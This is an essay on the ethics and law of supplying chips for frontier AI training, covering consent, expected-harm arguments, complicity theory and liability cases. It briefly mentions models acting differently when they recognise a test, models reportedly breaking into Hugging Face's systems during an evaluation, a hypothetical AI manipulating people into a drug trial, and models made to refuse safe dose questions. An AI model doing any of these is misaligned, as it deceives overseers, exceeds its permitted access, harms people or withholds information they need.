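Few activities pass every test. Someone who lives under a flight path and never flies has not consented to the risk, gains little and imposes no similar risk on the airline. But an aviation authority supervises the flights, and the airline can compensate the people it injures. Frontier training is unusual because it lacks these substitutes for consent as well.

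Häggström illustrates the lack of consent with a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless, but unlike AI developers, he asks the people he would put at risk. Häggström wants developers to have democratic consent, given through elections in which well-informed voters treat the risk from AI as a central issue. He doesn't think they need permission from every person on Earth, because giving everyone a veto would end most technological progress. No country has held such an election, and even a fair American one would leave out most of the people at risk.

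The developer does better on shared benefit. People in poor countries could gain more than anyone if AI helps to control malaria and tuberculosis. But this gain is only possible, and nobody has promised to deliver a share of it to people who can't pay. There is even less reciprocity. The developer's employees would die with everyone else, which gives them a reason to be careful, but a farmer in Kenya doesn't expose them to any comparable risk.

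Developers test models for dangerous abilities, and some have held models back. Häggström gives several reasons why testing may not be enough. Testers can't try every situation a model will meet, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Testing also exposes people to the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. He was thinking mainly of a model that manipulates its testers, but a year later OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which confirmed that testing can itself put people at risk.

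When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume that companies and governments took every cost-effective precaution, the estimates fell for all 24 types of risk, but the experts still gave five of them more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Competition makes such precautions less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that an American race to build superintelligence before China would push both countries to cut corners on safety. It adds that China doesn't yet appear bent on such a race. If both claims are right, a developer that says it must hurry because of China is helping to create the danger it cites. Häggström grants that fear of competitors may explain the hurry but doesn't accept it as an excuse.

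When nobody can measure the risk, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from evolution, arguing that we still don't know whether high intelligence helps a species survive in the long run. Putting the burden on developers seems the right default, because they choose whether to run the risk and know most about it. But the standard can't be certainty, because no bridge or vaccine could meet it either.

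For contractualists, compensation can make an objectionable risk acceptable. Rahul Kumar would permit air travel provided airlines take due care and anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Endörfer argues that those who judge objections in advance, as Kumar does, can't explain why injured people have that claim. Suppose Jeb, an Amish farmer, loses his left arm to debris falling from a plane. Before the accident, he could object only to a one-in-a-million chance of losing it, so by that reasoning the airline would owe him about a millionth of what the arm was worth. Endörfer calls this callous, and most people would agree.

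A developer could pay for the damage when its models break into a company's servers, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed a million people, which would come to $10 trillion at $10 million a life. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so any compensation would have to be paid in advance, which looked callous in Jeb's case. At the same value per life, a 2 per cent risk of extinction would call for $200,000 per person, or $1,640 trillion for 8.2 billion people, more than ten times what the world produces in a year. Many people would settle for less, and useful AI tools are compensation of a sort. But nobody has given the other people at risk a chance to refuse the deal.

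The last condition is approval by a legitimate body, but existing laws mostly set no limit on the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI that could cause a catastrophe, but that their rules have dealt with narrower problems such as privacy and discrimination. Until governments do more, everyone depends on the judgement of a few companies. *Ethical risk for AI* (Douglas and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of dependence as an ethical risk in itself, because people who can't control a decision can suffer when the decision-maker neglects its responsibilities.

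### The cost of waiting

The developer's best defence is that people will also die if it waits. Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped spread the fear of superintelligence, makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, nearly all of which he thinks superintelligence could cure. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas some writers compare it to Russian roulette.

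His simplest model compares how long people now living would live, on average, with and without superintelligence. Without it, they have about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would drop to 33 per cent.

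People could also wait while researchers made the technology safer. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during a year's wait. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by four percentage points, which outweighs the 2.5 per cent chance of dying in the meantime, but each later year cuts it by less. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is after about three years, when there is still a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies. If research removes only a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is after just eight months, when the risk is still nearly 19 per cent.

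How long to wait depends on the assumptions. People who care less about the distant future, or who dislike risking the years they already have, should wait longer. Those who are old, ill or poor should generally want to launch sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards powerful AI and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could make things worse, for example by moving the work to less careful countries.

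Binder (2021) got a similar result before Bostrom, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found it worrying that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

In his reply to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects above all that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". The lack of consent is the main weakness of the surgery comparison. A patient with heart disease may choose a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not operate on a whole ward without asking, even if doing so would raise the patients' average life expectancy. Häggström now suggests that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

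He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of death by 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom himself says few people would stake their lives on a coin toss that could double their remaining years. His model allows for some of this reluctance, but overriding the rest would be drastic paternalism.

Bostrom's model also leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from ever existing. He acknowledges the omission, and in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he adds that he would not call this the correct point of view or endorse it all things considered. He also accepts that people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence if doctors found a way to slow ageing without it. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, but someone who thought it fairly likely would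 have a good reason to wait.

Killing people is also morally different from failing to save them. A developer that goes ahead may cause everyone's death, whereas one that waits fails to prevent deaths it didn't cause, such as those from heart disease. The developer is in a better position than the mother in Christensen's transplant example, because it doesn't use anyone's death as a means and might cure the people it puts at risk. Even so, people who would have lived long anyway could fairly say that nobody had the right to risk their lives.

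Bostrom has an answer to the objection about consent, though he doesn't put it in these terms. The people who will die this year haven't agreed to wait, any more than the young have agreed to the risk. Stopping and continuing both impose something on someone, so a lack of consent can't by itself show that stopping is right. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that stopping harms no one, but a much weaker defence of a private company, because if both choices sacrifice somebody, people have more reason to want a fair public decision between them. The argument also doesn't excuse hasty testing, since Bostrom wants developers to be most careful at the end.

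### Three verdicts on the developer

The first possible verdict is that frontier training is *permissible*. Someone who agrees with Huang that there is no real risk of catastrophe will accept this verdict, as long as the developer deals properly with smaller harms. Someone who sees a serious risk might also accept it if they expect the next models to save enough lives, share Bostrom's view of the harm done by delay, and think existing laws provide enough public control. On McCarthy's view, the developer might still infringe everyone's rights, but it would have sufficient reason to do so, like the sick man who takes the drug.

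Alternatively, training may be *wrongful because careless*. The developer could have trained the model acceptably, but it rushed the tests or failed to watch what its models were doing. This verdict can differ between developers, and from year to year for the same developer. It is the easiest to support with evidence because it doesn't require knowing the chance of extinction. A company that takes nearly a week to discover that its own models have broken into another company has fallen short of reasonable care, even if the damage was small.

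The third verdict is that training is *wrongful however careful* the developer is. Yudkowsky and Soares think so because no available precaution would prevent disaster. Häggström thinks so because developers can't give meaningful assurance that their models won't kill everyone. Someone who finds both views too pessimistic could still reach this verdict by holding that no company may gamble with everyone's life without a mandate, just as the taxi driver may not jump the bridge merely because he is a very good driver. The case is much stronger against a run that might produce superintelligence than against one that slightly improves a coding assistant. Unlike carelessness, the lack of a mandate is a fault the developer can't correct by itself, because only the people at risk, or a body that represents them, can give permission.

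## Deciding whether the supplier shares in a wrong

If frontier training wrongs people, the chip supplier helped make that wrong possible. So did the power company, the landlord and the engineers' mathematics teachers, but few people would blame them all equally. To judge the supplier, we need to know which helpers share in a wrong and how much blame each deserves.

### Acting through someone else

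Complicity is *derivative*, meaning that a helper answers for a wrong only because someone else commits it. In *Complicity and Causality*, the legal philosopher John Gardner (2007) illustrates this with a hired killer. Someone who pays a hitman to kill an enemy causes the enemy's death, but only the hitman is the killer. The hitman is the principal, and the person who pays him is an accomplice, who makes a difference through him. The hitman answers for the killing, and the accomplice answers for bringing it about.

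A chip supplier likewise affects people through what the developer does, so it can be an accomplice only if the developer wrongs someone.

Gardner thinks a helper is complicit in a wrong only if the help has some effect on it. If a burglar breaks in with borrowed tools, the lender has assisted, even if the burglar could have got in without the tools. If the tools had no effect on the burglary, the lender only tried to help, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. By this test, a supplier contributes to a training run whenever the developer uses the supplier's chips, even if a competitor had similar ones in stock.

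Gardner also answers the arms dealer who says that someone else would sell anyway. The dealer can use a rival's sales to justify his own only if he sold in order to prevent them, and hardly any arms dealer does. A chip supplier might have a better claim if it sold to a careful developer to stop a careless one from taking the lead, but not if it would have sold to either.

### A formula for blame

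In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin try to work out how much blame an accomplice deserves. In a later précis, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they distinguish complicity from joint wrongdoing, such as a gang's bank robbery, in which every member is a principal and bears full responsibility. They also distinguish it from associations that have no effect on the wrong, such as pardoning it long afterwards.

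The web page *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out their formula:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

- *Responsibility* depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew it was contributing, and knew that what it contributed to was wrong. Ignorance is no excuse if the helper could and should have found out. If any of the three conditions is missing altogether, responsibility is zero.
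- *Badness* is how bad the principal's wrong is.
- *Contribution* is how much the help matters to the wrong. It is greater if the wrong couldn't have happened without the help, if few steps separate the two, if the helper can't take the help back, or if the helper had a part in the planning.
- *Shared purpose* is how far the helper wants what the wrongdoer wants, how strongly, and how much this guides what the helper does.

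A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery, but he bears no responsibility or blame because he doesn't act voluntarily. A gun seller who cares only about the money doesn't share the robbers' purpose, but he can still deserve a lot of blame because he knows what he is contributing to.

Badness measures how serious the wrong is, which Lepora and Goodin keep separate from how guilty the principal is. In one of their examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills another woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. So a supplier can't clear itself by showing that the developer meant well. If the developer sincerely believed its tests were adequate, but the supplier had good evidence that they weren't, the supplier could even be more to blame than the developer.

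Lepora and Goodin describe the blame as *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the helper but other reasons may outweigh it. An aid agency might supply a warlord because people will starve if it doesn't. Lepora and Goodin would accept that this may be the lesser evil but still call it an evil. Gardner would first consider at least some of the agency's reasons before deciding whether to call it an accomplice. An AI supplier that points to new medicines offers this kind of reason, and on both accounts the reason has to be good enough.

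### Scoring arms and chips

Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, so blame runs from 0 to 2. The table compares a company that arms an abusive regime with a chip supplier under each of the three verdicts on the developer.

| Sale (all values stipulated) | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms for an abusive regime | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
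| Chips, if training is permissible | any | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips, if training is wrongful because careless | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Chips, if training is wrongful however careful | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The arms company knows that the regime shoots protesters and sells to it freely, so its responsibility is 1. It doesn't care whether the regime uses the rifles, so it shares no wrongful purpose. The regime has other suppliers, so the company's contribution is only 0.5. The table uses the same figure for the chip supplier to make the rows easier to compare.

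If training is permissible, the developer wrongs nobody, so badness is zero and there is no wrongful purpose to share. The other factors then make no difference. Even a supplier that provided every chip and encouraged the developer would deserve no blame as an accomplice.

If the developer is careless, badness rises above zero. The supplier knows that the developer is using its chips for frontier training but may not know that the developer is rushing its tests. The supplier could have asked, so its responsibility is 0.5. Both companies want a successful model, but carelessness is not one of the supplier's aims.

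A supplier's responsibility can change between one sale and the next. Once the break-in at Hugging Face became public, a supplier that kept selling to OpenAI without asking what had changed could no longer say it didn't know. If that raised its responsibility from 0.5 to 1, its blame would double from 0.1 to 0.2.

If training is wrong however careful the developer is, the supplier may know all the relevant facts and still not see the wrong, because it believes, like many informed people, that the training is justified. But in this case it shares some of the developer's purpose, because the wrong is the training itself, which the supplier wants to succeed. Neither the supplier nor the developer wants a catastrophe, so 0.2 seems high enough.

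A supplier whose engineers help speed up a developer's software, as Nvidia's do, contributes more than one that only delivers hardware. If it also pressed the developer to launch sooner, it would share in the developer's carelessness.

These values are guesses, and others would put the arms company below the chip supplier. Only the zero is secure.

The formula has a flaw because the shared-purpose term leaves out badness. Someone who eagerly helps a friend dodge a bus fare would score at least 1, more than twice as much as the arms company. Multiplying shared purpose by badness would fix this. The score in the last row of the table would fall only from 0.3 to 0.28, and a supplier to permissible training would score zero even if it shared all of the developer's aims.

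### The badness of a risk

No catastrophe has happened, so it isn't obvious how to score the badness of a wrong that consists of imposing a risk. Scoring it as if everyone had died would make Smith's gunman, whose revolver didn't fire, as bad as a murderer, but scoring it as zero until someone dies would imply that he did nothing bad.

Expected harm lies between these extremes. In the earlier example, training had a 2 per cent chance of killing 8.2 billion people, or 164 million expected deaths. The supplier's sales accounted for 0.05 of the 2 percentage points, or a fortieth of the risk. A fortieth of 164 million is 4.1 million, the same expected harm as before. So when badness is measured as expected harm, multiplying it by the supplier's contribution gives the harm the supplier can expect to add.

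Contribution has to be the supplier's share of the risk. Entering 1 in 2,000, the amount by which the supplier raises the chance of catastrophe, would again discount twice for the probability of catastrophe and give only 82,000 deaths.

Expected harm alone can't measure badness, though, because permissible training also carries expected harm. Only the risk that the developer isn't entitled to impose should count. If reasonable care would have halved a risk of two percentage points, a careless developer wrongfully imposes one point, or 82 million expected deaths. If no company may impose the risk at all, both points count. The table therefore gives careless training half the badness of training that is wrongful however careful the developer is.

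On the same scale, a regime that kills 4,000 people would count for very little. Most people would reject that comparison, with some reason, because the regime kills people to silence them, whereas the developer hopes that nobody dies. But nobody knows how many expected deaths from a side effect are as bad as one deliberate killing. The table lists the regime and the most serious wrong in frontier training as equally bad, which some readers will think too generous to the regime and others too generous to the developer.

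### A duty of the supplier's own

A man who hands a loaded pistol to a toddler isn't complicit in a wrong, because toddlers can't do wrong. But he still wrongs the people nearby, because he has a duty of his own not to endanger them. An AI supplier may have a similar duty not to add to unjustified risk, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

An argument in the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* (2017) supports this. A man asks a friend to kill an innocent enemy of his, and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance the friend will do it. In another version, the man builds a killing machine that works 60 per cent of the time. The enemy dies in both. Bazargan-Forward thinks the man is liable on the same basis each time, because he culpably did something that caused the death, even though in the first version it depended on the friend's choice. He says the same of someone who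 gives a robber a gun for a quarter of the loot, and concludes that many ordinary cases of complicity need no special theory.

Gardner distinguishes the friend from the machine because the friend, unlike a machine, has to answer for the killing. But he also thinks the man causes the death through his friend, so he still holds the man responsible. The disagreement is mainly about whether the man answers for his friend's wrong or only for his own actions.

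Bazargan-Forward's examples are crimes that the helper wants to happen, so applying his reasoning to chip sales requires a further step, which Steigleder's rule about risk helps justify. If people need sufficient reasons to expose others to serious danger, it is hard to see why that rule would apply only to the last person in the chain.

The two views usually agree when frontier training is permissible, because the benefits that justify the developer's risk also justify the supplier's part in it. They can disagree when a supplier has several such customers. Suppose five developers each impose a 0.4 per cent risk while looking for the same cure for malaria. Each might be justified if it were the only one, but the world needs the cure only once, and the five risks add up to about 2 per cent. The developers may not know what the others are doing, so perhaps none of them is to blame. A supplier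 that equips all five knows about the combined risk, and on one of the two views it would have to justify the whole 2 per cent.

The supplier's own duty can also be less strict than the rule against complicity. Suppose a sale to a slightly careless developer stops a reckless one from getting ahead and reduces the total risk. The supplier hasn't added to the danger, so it has met its own duty. But it has still contributed to the careless developer's wrong. Under Gardner's account, it could justify this only if stopping the reckless developer was part of its reason for selling.

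Bazargan-Forward doesn't think causation explains every case. He imagines hundreds of criminals who each give a little money to hire an assassin. They raise far more than the job costs, so no single donation makes any difference, but every donor seems liable for the murder. He suggests this is because the organiser acts on their behalf. That explanation fits a chip sale poorly, because developers train models for themselves. It fits an investor slightly better, since investors give a company money to use in their interest. Nvidia, which has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, might therefore bear more responsibility as an investor than as a seller, though most investors let the company choose its projects.

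### When the supplier is unsure

In practice a supplier won't know for certain whether its customer is acting wrongly. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the training is permissible, a 30 per cent chance that it is careless and a 20 per cent chance that it is wrong however carefully it is done. The average of the table's blame scores, weighted by these chances, is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.09. But the blame the supplier actually deserves will be 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on facts about the customer's training, and the average doesn't determine whether it should sell.

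In Lepora and Goodin's formula, ignorance reduces a helper's responsibility. To avoid rewarding helpers for not looking, they count what a helper should have known and require it to put enough time and effort into finding out. This works well when the concern is a developer's carelessness, because a supplier can ask how the developer tests its models. It works less well when the dispute is about whether any company may gamble with everyone's life, because investigating a developer can't settle that.

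A supplier considering its own duty can treat its doubts about the developer as part of the risk. In the earlier calculation, its sales saved a million lives but caused 4.1 million expected deaths if the developer was careless and 820,000 if it took good precautions. If both are equally likely, the sales cause 2.46 million expected deaths, more than twice as many as the lives they save.

The supplier can sell without being certain that the developer is careful. If *q* is the chance that the developer is careless, the sales break even when 820,000 + *q* × 3.28 million = 1 million, or when *q* is about 5.5 per cent. With these numbers, the supplier should sell only if it is about 95 per cent sure that the developer is careful. It can find out more about the developer's care before it signs the contract, but it may never learn whether the developer was guilty of anything.

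The calculation doesn't entirely avoid the moral dispute, because it assumes that a risky activity is justified if it is expected to save more lives than it takes. Someone who thinks a developer needs the public's permission will say that the supplier needs it too. Still, the supplier's own duty is the better guide before a sale, since it starts from what the supplier can know. Complicity better explains why urging a careless developer on is worse than reluctantly selling it the same chips.

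### Sugar and morphine

American law on helping with a crime has much the same structure as Lepora and Goodin's account. Two old cases show how much a seller has to do before it shares in a customer's crime. Both were conspiracy cases, and conspiracy requires an agreement, but judges have since used the later case to explain aiding and abetting too.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants had sold sugar, yeast and cans, some of which ended up with illegal distillers. There was evidence that some of the sellers knew what their goods were for. The U.S. Supreme Court still cleared the defendants of conspiracy, because a seller who doesn't know about the distillers' conspiracy doesn't join it just by selling supplies for illegal spirits.

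Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo. It supplied John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939 Direct Sales was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, enough for 400 average doses a day. He sold them illegally to addicts and dealers.

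Direct Sales also sought this business. It offered 50 per cent discounts on narcotics, and once sent Tate a letter with a red sticker suggesting that he anticipate his future needs. In 1936 the Bureau of Narcotics warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source. When the bureau later suggested dropping the discounts, the company dropped them but lowered its prices by the same amount.

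The judges thought it mattered that morphine was a restricted drug. Anyone can buy sugar, and a large order may come from a large bakery. The legal market for morphine is small, so a huge order from a village doctor shows that something is wrong, and advertising it mostly creates more addicts. But even for restricted goods, they said, knowing about the customer's crime doesn't always make the seller guilty. Direct Sales was guilty because it had encouraged Tate's business over several years and had a stake in it.

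A supplier can learn as much about a customer's plans from an order for 100,000 AI chips as Direct Sales could from Tate's orders. A large supplier may also encourage its customer with early access to new products, visiting engineers and even investment. If frontier training were a crime, some suppliers would look more like Direct Sales than like the sugar merchants. But it is lawful, so a large order shows only that the developer is doing what it openly says it does. Knowingly selling chips to a smuggler would be much more like selling the morphine.

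### Social networks and gun makers

In January 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the terrorist group ISIS. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the attack, because ISIS had used their services to recruit and raise money. The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

The justices started from three requirements that an earlier court had set out. Someone else must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury, the defendant must have been generally aware of its part in illegal or wrongful activity, and the defendant must have knowingly and substantially helped with the wrong. Judges decide whether help is substantial by looking at factors such as the nature of the act, how much help was given and for how long, and the helper's state of mind. These are close to Lepora and Goodin's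 factors. More of one can make up for less of another, so a helper who knew a great deal may be liable for fairly modest help.

The family met the first two requirements but not the third. ISIS had plainly done wrong, and the companies knew that it used their services. However, the companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and nobody alleged that ISIS had used their sites to plan the attack. The companies had failed to remove ISIS's material, but the family couldn't point to any duty to do so. The justices worried that ordinary merchants might otherwise be liable for any misuse of their goods, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

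A chip supplier may have a contract with a single developer and its own engineers in that developer's offices, so it can't claim the distance that Twitter had from one user among a billion. But the developer, unlike ISIS, hasn't committed a wrongful act that caused an injury, at least by training a model. Even if putting people at risk already wrongs them, as Smith and Steigleder think, a risk that hasn't hurt anyone doesn't meet the requirement of an injury. The break-in at Hugging Face did cause some damage, but anyone suing OpenAI's suppliers over it would have to show that the suppliers knowingly helped with it, and selling the chips wouldn't be enough.

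In June 2025 the Supreme Court considered Mexico's lawsuit against seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached Mexican drug cartels. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, by a lawyer who had signed a brief supporting Mexico, cites the Mexican government's estimate that smugglers brought in 200,000 guns a year from the United States.

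Federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over other people's crimes, but not if they knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. Mexico therefore argued that gun makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers. This persuaded a lower court, which imagined a manufacturer at the border passing guns through a distributor and a dealer to known cartel buyers, then supplying more when the dealer asked.

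The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She had little doubt that some dealers sell to traffickers and that the manufacturers know this. But Mexico hadn't identified those dealers or any specific illegal sale. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico hadn't shown that the manufacturers kept track of the dealers. The manufacturers could have done more to cut off the criminals, but failing to stop someone is rarely aiding and abetting. The cartels' liking for their military-style rifles didn't matter either, since many law-abiding Americans buy the same ones.

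Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, which had given its worst customer special treatment. The gun makers can still be sued if they do something similar. But Mexico couldn't win by showing that they had merely been careless, because the law that protects gun makers rules that out.

### Cisco in China

*Cisco* is the most disturbing of these cases because the American company allegedly helped build a tool of repression. The plaintiffs practised Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999. They said that officials had tortured them, and that Cisco had designed the Golden Shield, the surveillance system that helped the authorities find them.

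Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) recounts the allegations. Chinese engineers couldn't build the surveillance system their government wanted, so the government invited American companies to bid. Cisco's executives met Chinese leaders and expressed support for the campaign against Falun Gong, and the company's brochures advertised its products as useful for that campaign. Its engineers then built tools to identify believers from their internet activity, and later added video surveillance with facial recognition. Nobody has proved these allegations at trial, because the case never got that far.

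If the allegations are true, Cisco did far more than the gun makers, because it sold directly to the people who did the harm, fitted its product to their purpose and wanted them to know it had done so. On the scale used for the arms company, a responsibility of 1, badness of 0.8, contribution of 0.8 and shared purpose of 0.5 would give Cisco a blame score of 1.14, nearly three times the arms company's. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* would support a harsher judgment, since it describes consultants who install a biometric database for an oppressive regime as joint principals in the harm.

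Cisco won anyway, in June 2026, because the Supreme Court held that courts can't create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, the law the plaintiffs mainly relied on. The statute lets federal courts hear claims by foreigners over violations of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, said only Congress can create new grounds for bringing such claims, partly because these cases affect foreign policy. If the plaintiffs couldn't sue over the abuses themselves, they couldn't sue Cisco for aiding those abuses.

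One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under a 1991 law that lets victims sue anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. Eight justices thought the law didn't cover people who merely help a torturer. Sotomayor dissented on both points.

The majority never said that Cisco had behaved acceptably, and they recognised that such cases often involve "heinous and inhumane acts". In the Supreme Court, Cisco didn't dispute that international law holds people liable for aiding such abuses.

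### What the missing wrong proves

A lawsuit for aiding and abetting would fail against a supplier to frontier training, even if the supplier is very close to its customer, because the customer isn't breaking the law by training a model. Mexico's suit failed instead because the gun makers kept well away from the dealers who broke the law. The lack of a wrong doesn't rule out strict liability, which can apply to dangerous activities even when nobody is at fault.

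The supplier's legal safety doesn't prove that it is morally better than an arms seller. The gun makers also avoided liability, although people had used their products in thousands of crimes, and so did a company accused of helping torturers find their victims. Since the doctrine protects all of them, it can't establish the moral difference between selling arms and selling chips.

The supplier's legal position could also change while the training remained just as dangerous. If Congress banned the training of superintelligence, as Sanders has proposed, a developer that carried on would be breaking the law, and a supplier that knowingly equipped it could be in the position of Direct Sales.

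## Choosing a closer comparison: blasting, nuclear power and pathogen research

Aiding and abetting requires a wrongdoer, and a developer that trains a model lawfully and carefully may not be one. Other branches of law deal with people whose work is permitted and useful but could end in disaster. Examples are a quarry owner who sets off explosives, a company that runs a nuclear reactor and a virologist who studies bird flu. Like the developer, they don't aim to cause harm. They also have suppliers, and lawmakers place very different requirements on the suppliers in each field.

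### Blasting

Someone who sues over an accident usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A person hit by flying rock from a dynamite blast doesn't have to, because American courts class blasting as an *abnormally dangerous activity*, a lawful activity that stays seriously dangerous despite reasonable care. The operator of such an activity pays for the harm it causes without proof of fault, a rule called strict liability. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved is careful, and it must not be in common usage. Driving fails the second condition because nearly everyone does it.

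Tunnels and mines need dynamite, as Porcaro explains, and debris may land in the wrong place however careful the blaster is. If victims had to prove carelessness, a careful blaster's neighbours would bear part of the cost of a tunnel from which other people profit. Ramakrishnan cites *Powell v. Fall*, an English case of 1880, for the reasoning behind the rule that victims need not prove carelessness. An owner who makes money from a dangerous machine can afford to pay for the damage it does, and if the machine doesn't earn enough to cover that damage, the public is better off without it.

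Strict liability makes the blaster bear the cost of the damage without punishing him or implying that he did anything wrong. That makes it attractive for frontier training, where people disagree sharply about whether the developer wrongs anyone.

In his 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development like blasting or keeping a pet tiger. He thinks courts consider too little in negligence cases. If he ran someone over in his SUV, the court would ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer had run the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have trained the model at all. A negligence suit can therefore hold a developer liable for carelessness, but not for training a model that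 would be wrong to train even with great care. Under strict liability, the developer pays in both cases, and also when the training was permissible.

Weil sees that this fails for disasters too large for any company to pay for. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, when a model does modest harm that could easily have been much worse. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part when volunteers are scarce.

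Whether this works depends on how often near misses happen. Suppose a developer, with insurance, could pay at most $10 billion. A catastrophe that killed about a million people would cost $10 trillion at the value used earlier. Courts could spread that cost over near misses if there were 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, but if there were only ten, the payments would cover just $100 billion. Courts would also have to estimate how bad each near miss might have been, and Weil admits that researchers still need to develop ways to do this.

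### Who would pay for an AI disaster

In July 2026 two proposals applied the blasting rule to AI, and they treat suppliers differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a draft bill for legislators to adopt. It would make developers strictly liable if a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying the model had acted on its own. A developer that published its model for anyone to download would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

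The bill would exempt "infrastructure providers", along with universities, users and companies that build products on someone else's model. It would also void any contract that made an exempt party cover the developer's losses. Google would therefore be liable for a catastrophe that Gemini caused, but not for one that Claude caused, even if Anthropic had trained Claude on Google's chips.

Porcaro goes further, suggesting that a hosting provider and the person using a model might be "jointly and severally liable", meaning a victim could collect the full amount from either. A cloud company that runs a developer's model on its own machines could well count as a hosting provider, but the term would be much harder to apply to a company that had only sold the chips.

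He concedes that courts have traditionally limited this kind of liability to physical injury and property damage. The doctrine therefore fits a catastrophe better than it fits anything that has happened so far. This is awkward for his proposal because the break-in that prompted it was a theft of data.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the better rule, mainly because much of the benefit of a frontier model goes to people who never pay the developer. Strict liability would make the developer pay for all the harm while it collected only some of the benefit. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet, and another that makes sending e-mail so easy that a criminal infects more computers. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay just because its model was useful to a criminal.

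In another of his examples, a university carelessly adapts a sound general-purpose model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university should pay, but the original developer should not unless it had some reason to expect carelessness.

Ramakrishnan worries most about how developers would protect themselves from liability. A company that had to pay whenever someone used accurate information about drug doses for self-harm would make its model refuse to discuss doses, even though far more people need the information to stay safe. Weil and other defenders of strict liability reply that governments can subsidise beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the company's reason to refuse questions about doses.

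These are good objections to strict liability for everything a model does, but they matter less to the Future of Life Institute's bill, which leaves harms below its thresholds to existing law. Ramakrishnan also objects to a narrower rule covering only abnormally dangerous abilities. He asks whether finding flaws in complicated software would count, and then whether finding them in simple software would. The bill avoids that difficulty because its thresholds are based on the size of the harm.

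He also points out that frontier training may become common as more companies learn to do it, and would then fail the Restatement's test. But even with a few dozen developers, frontier training would still be far less common than driving.

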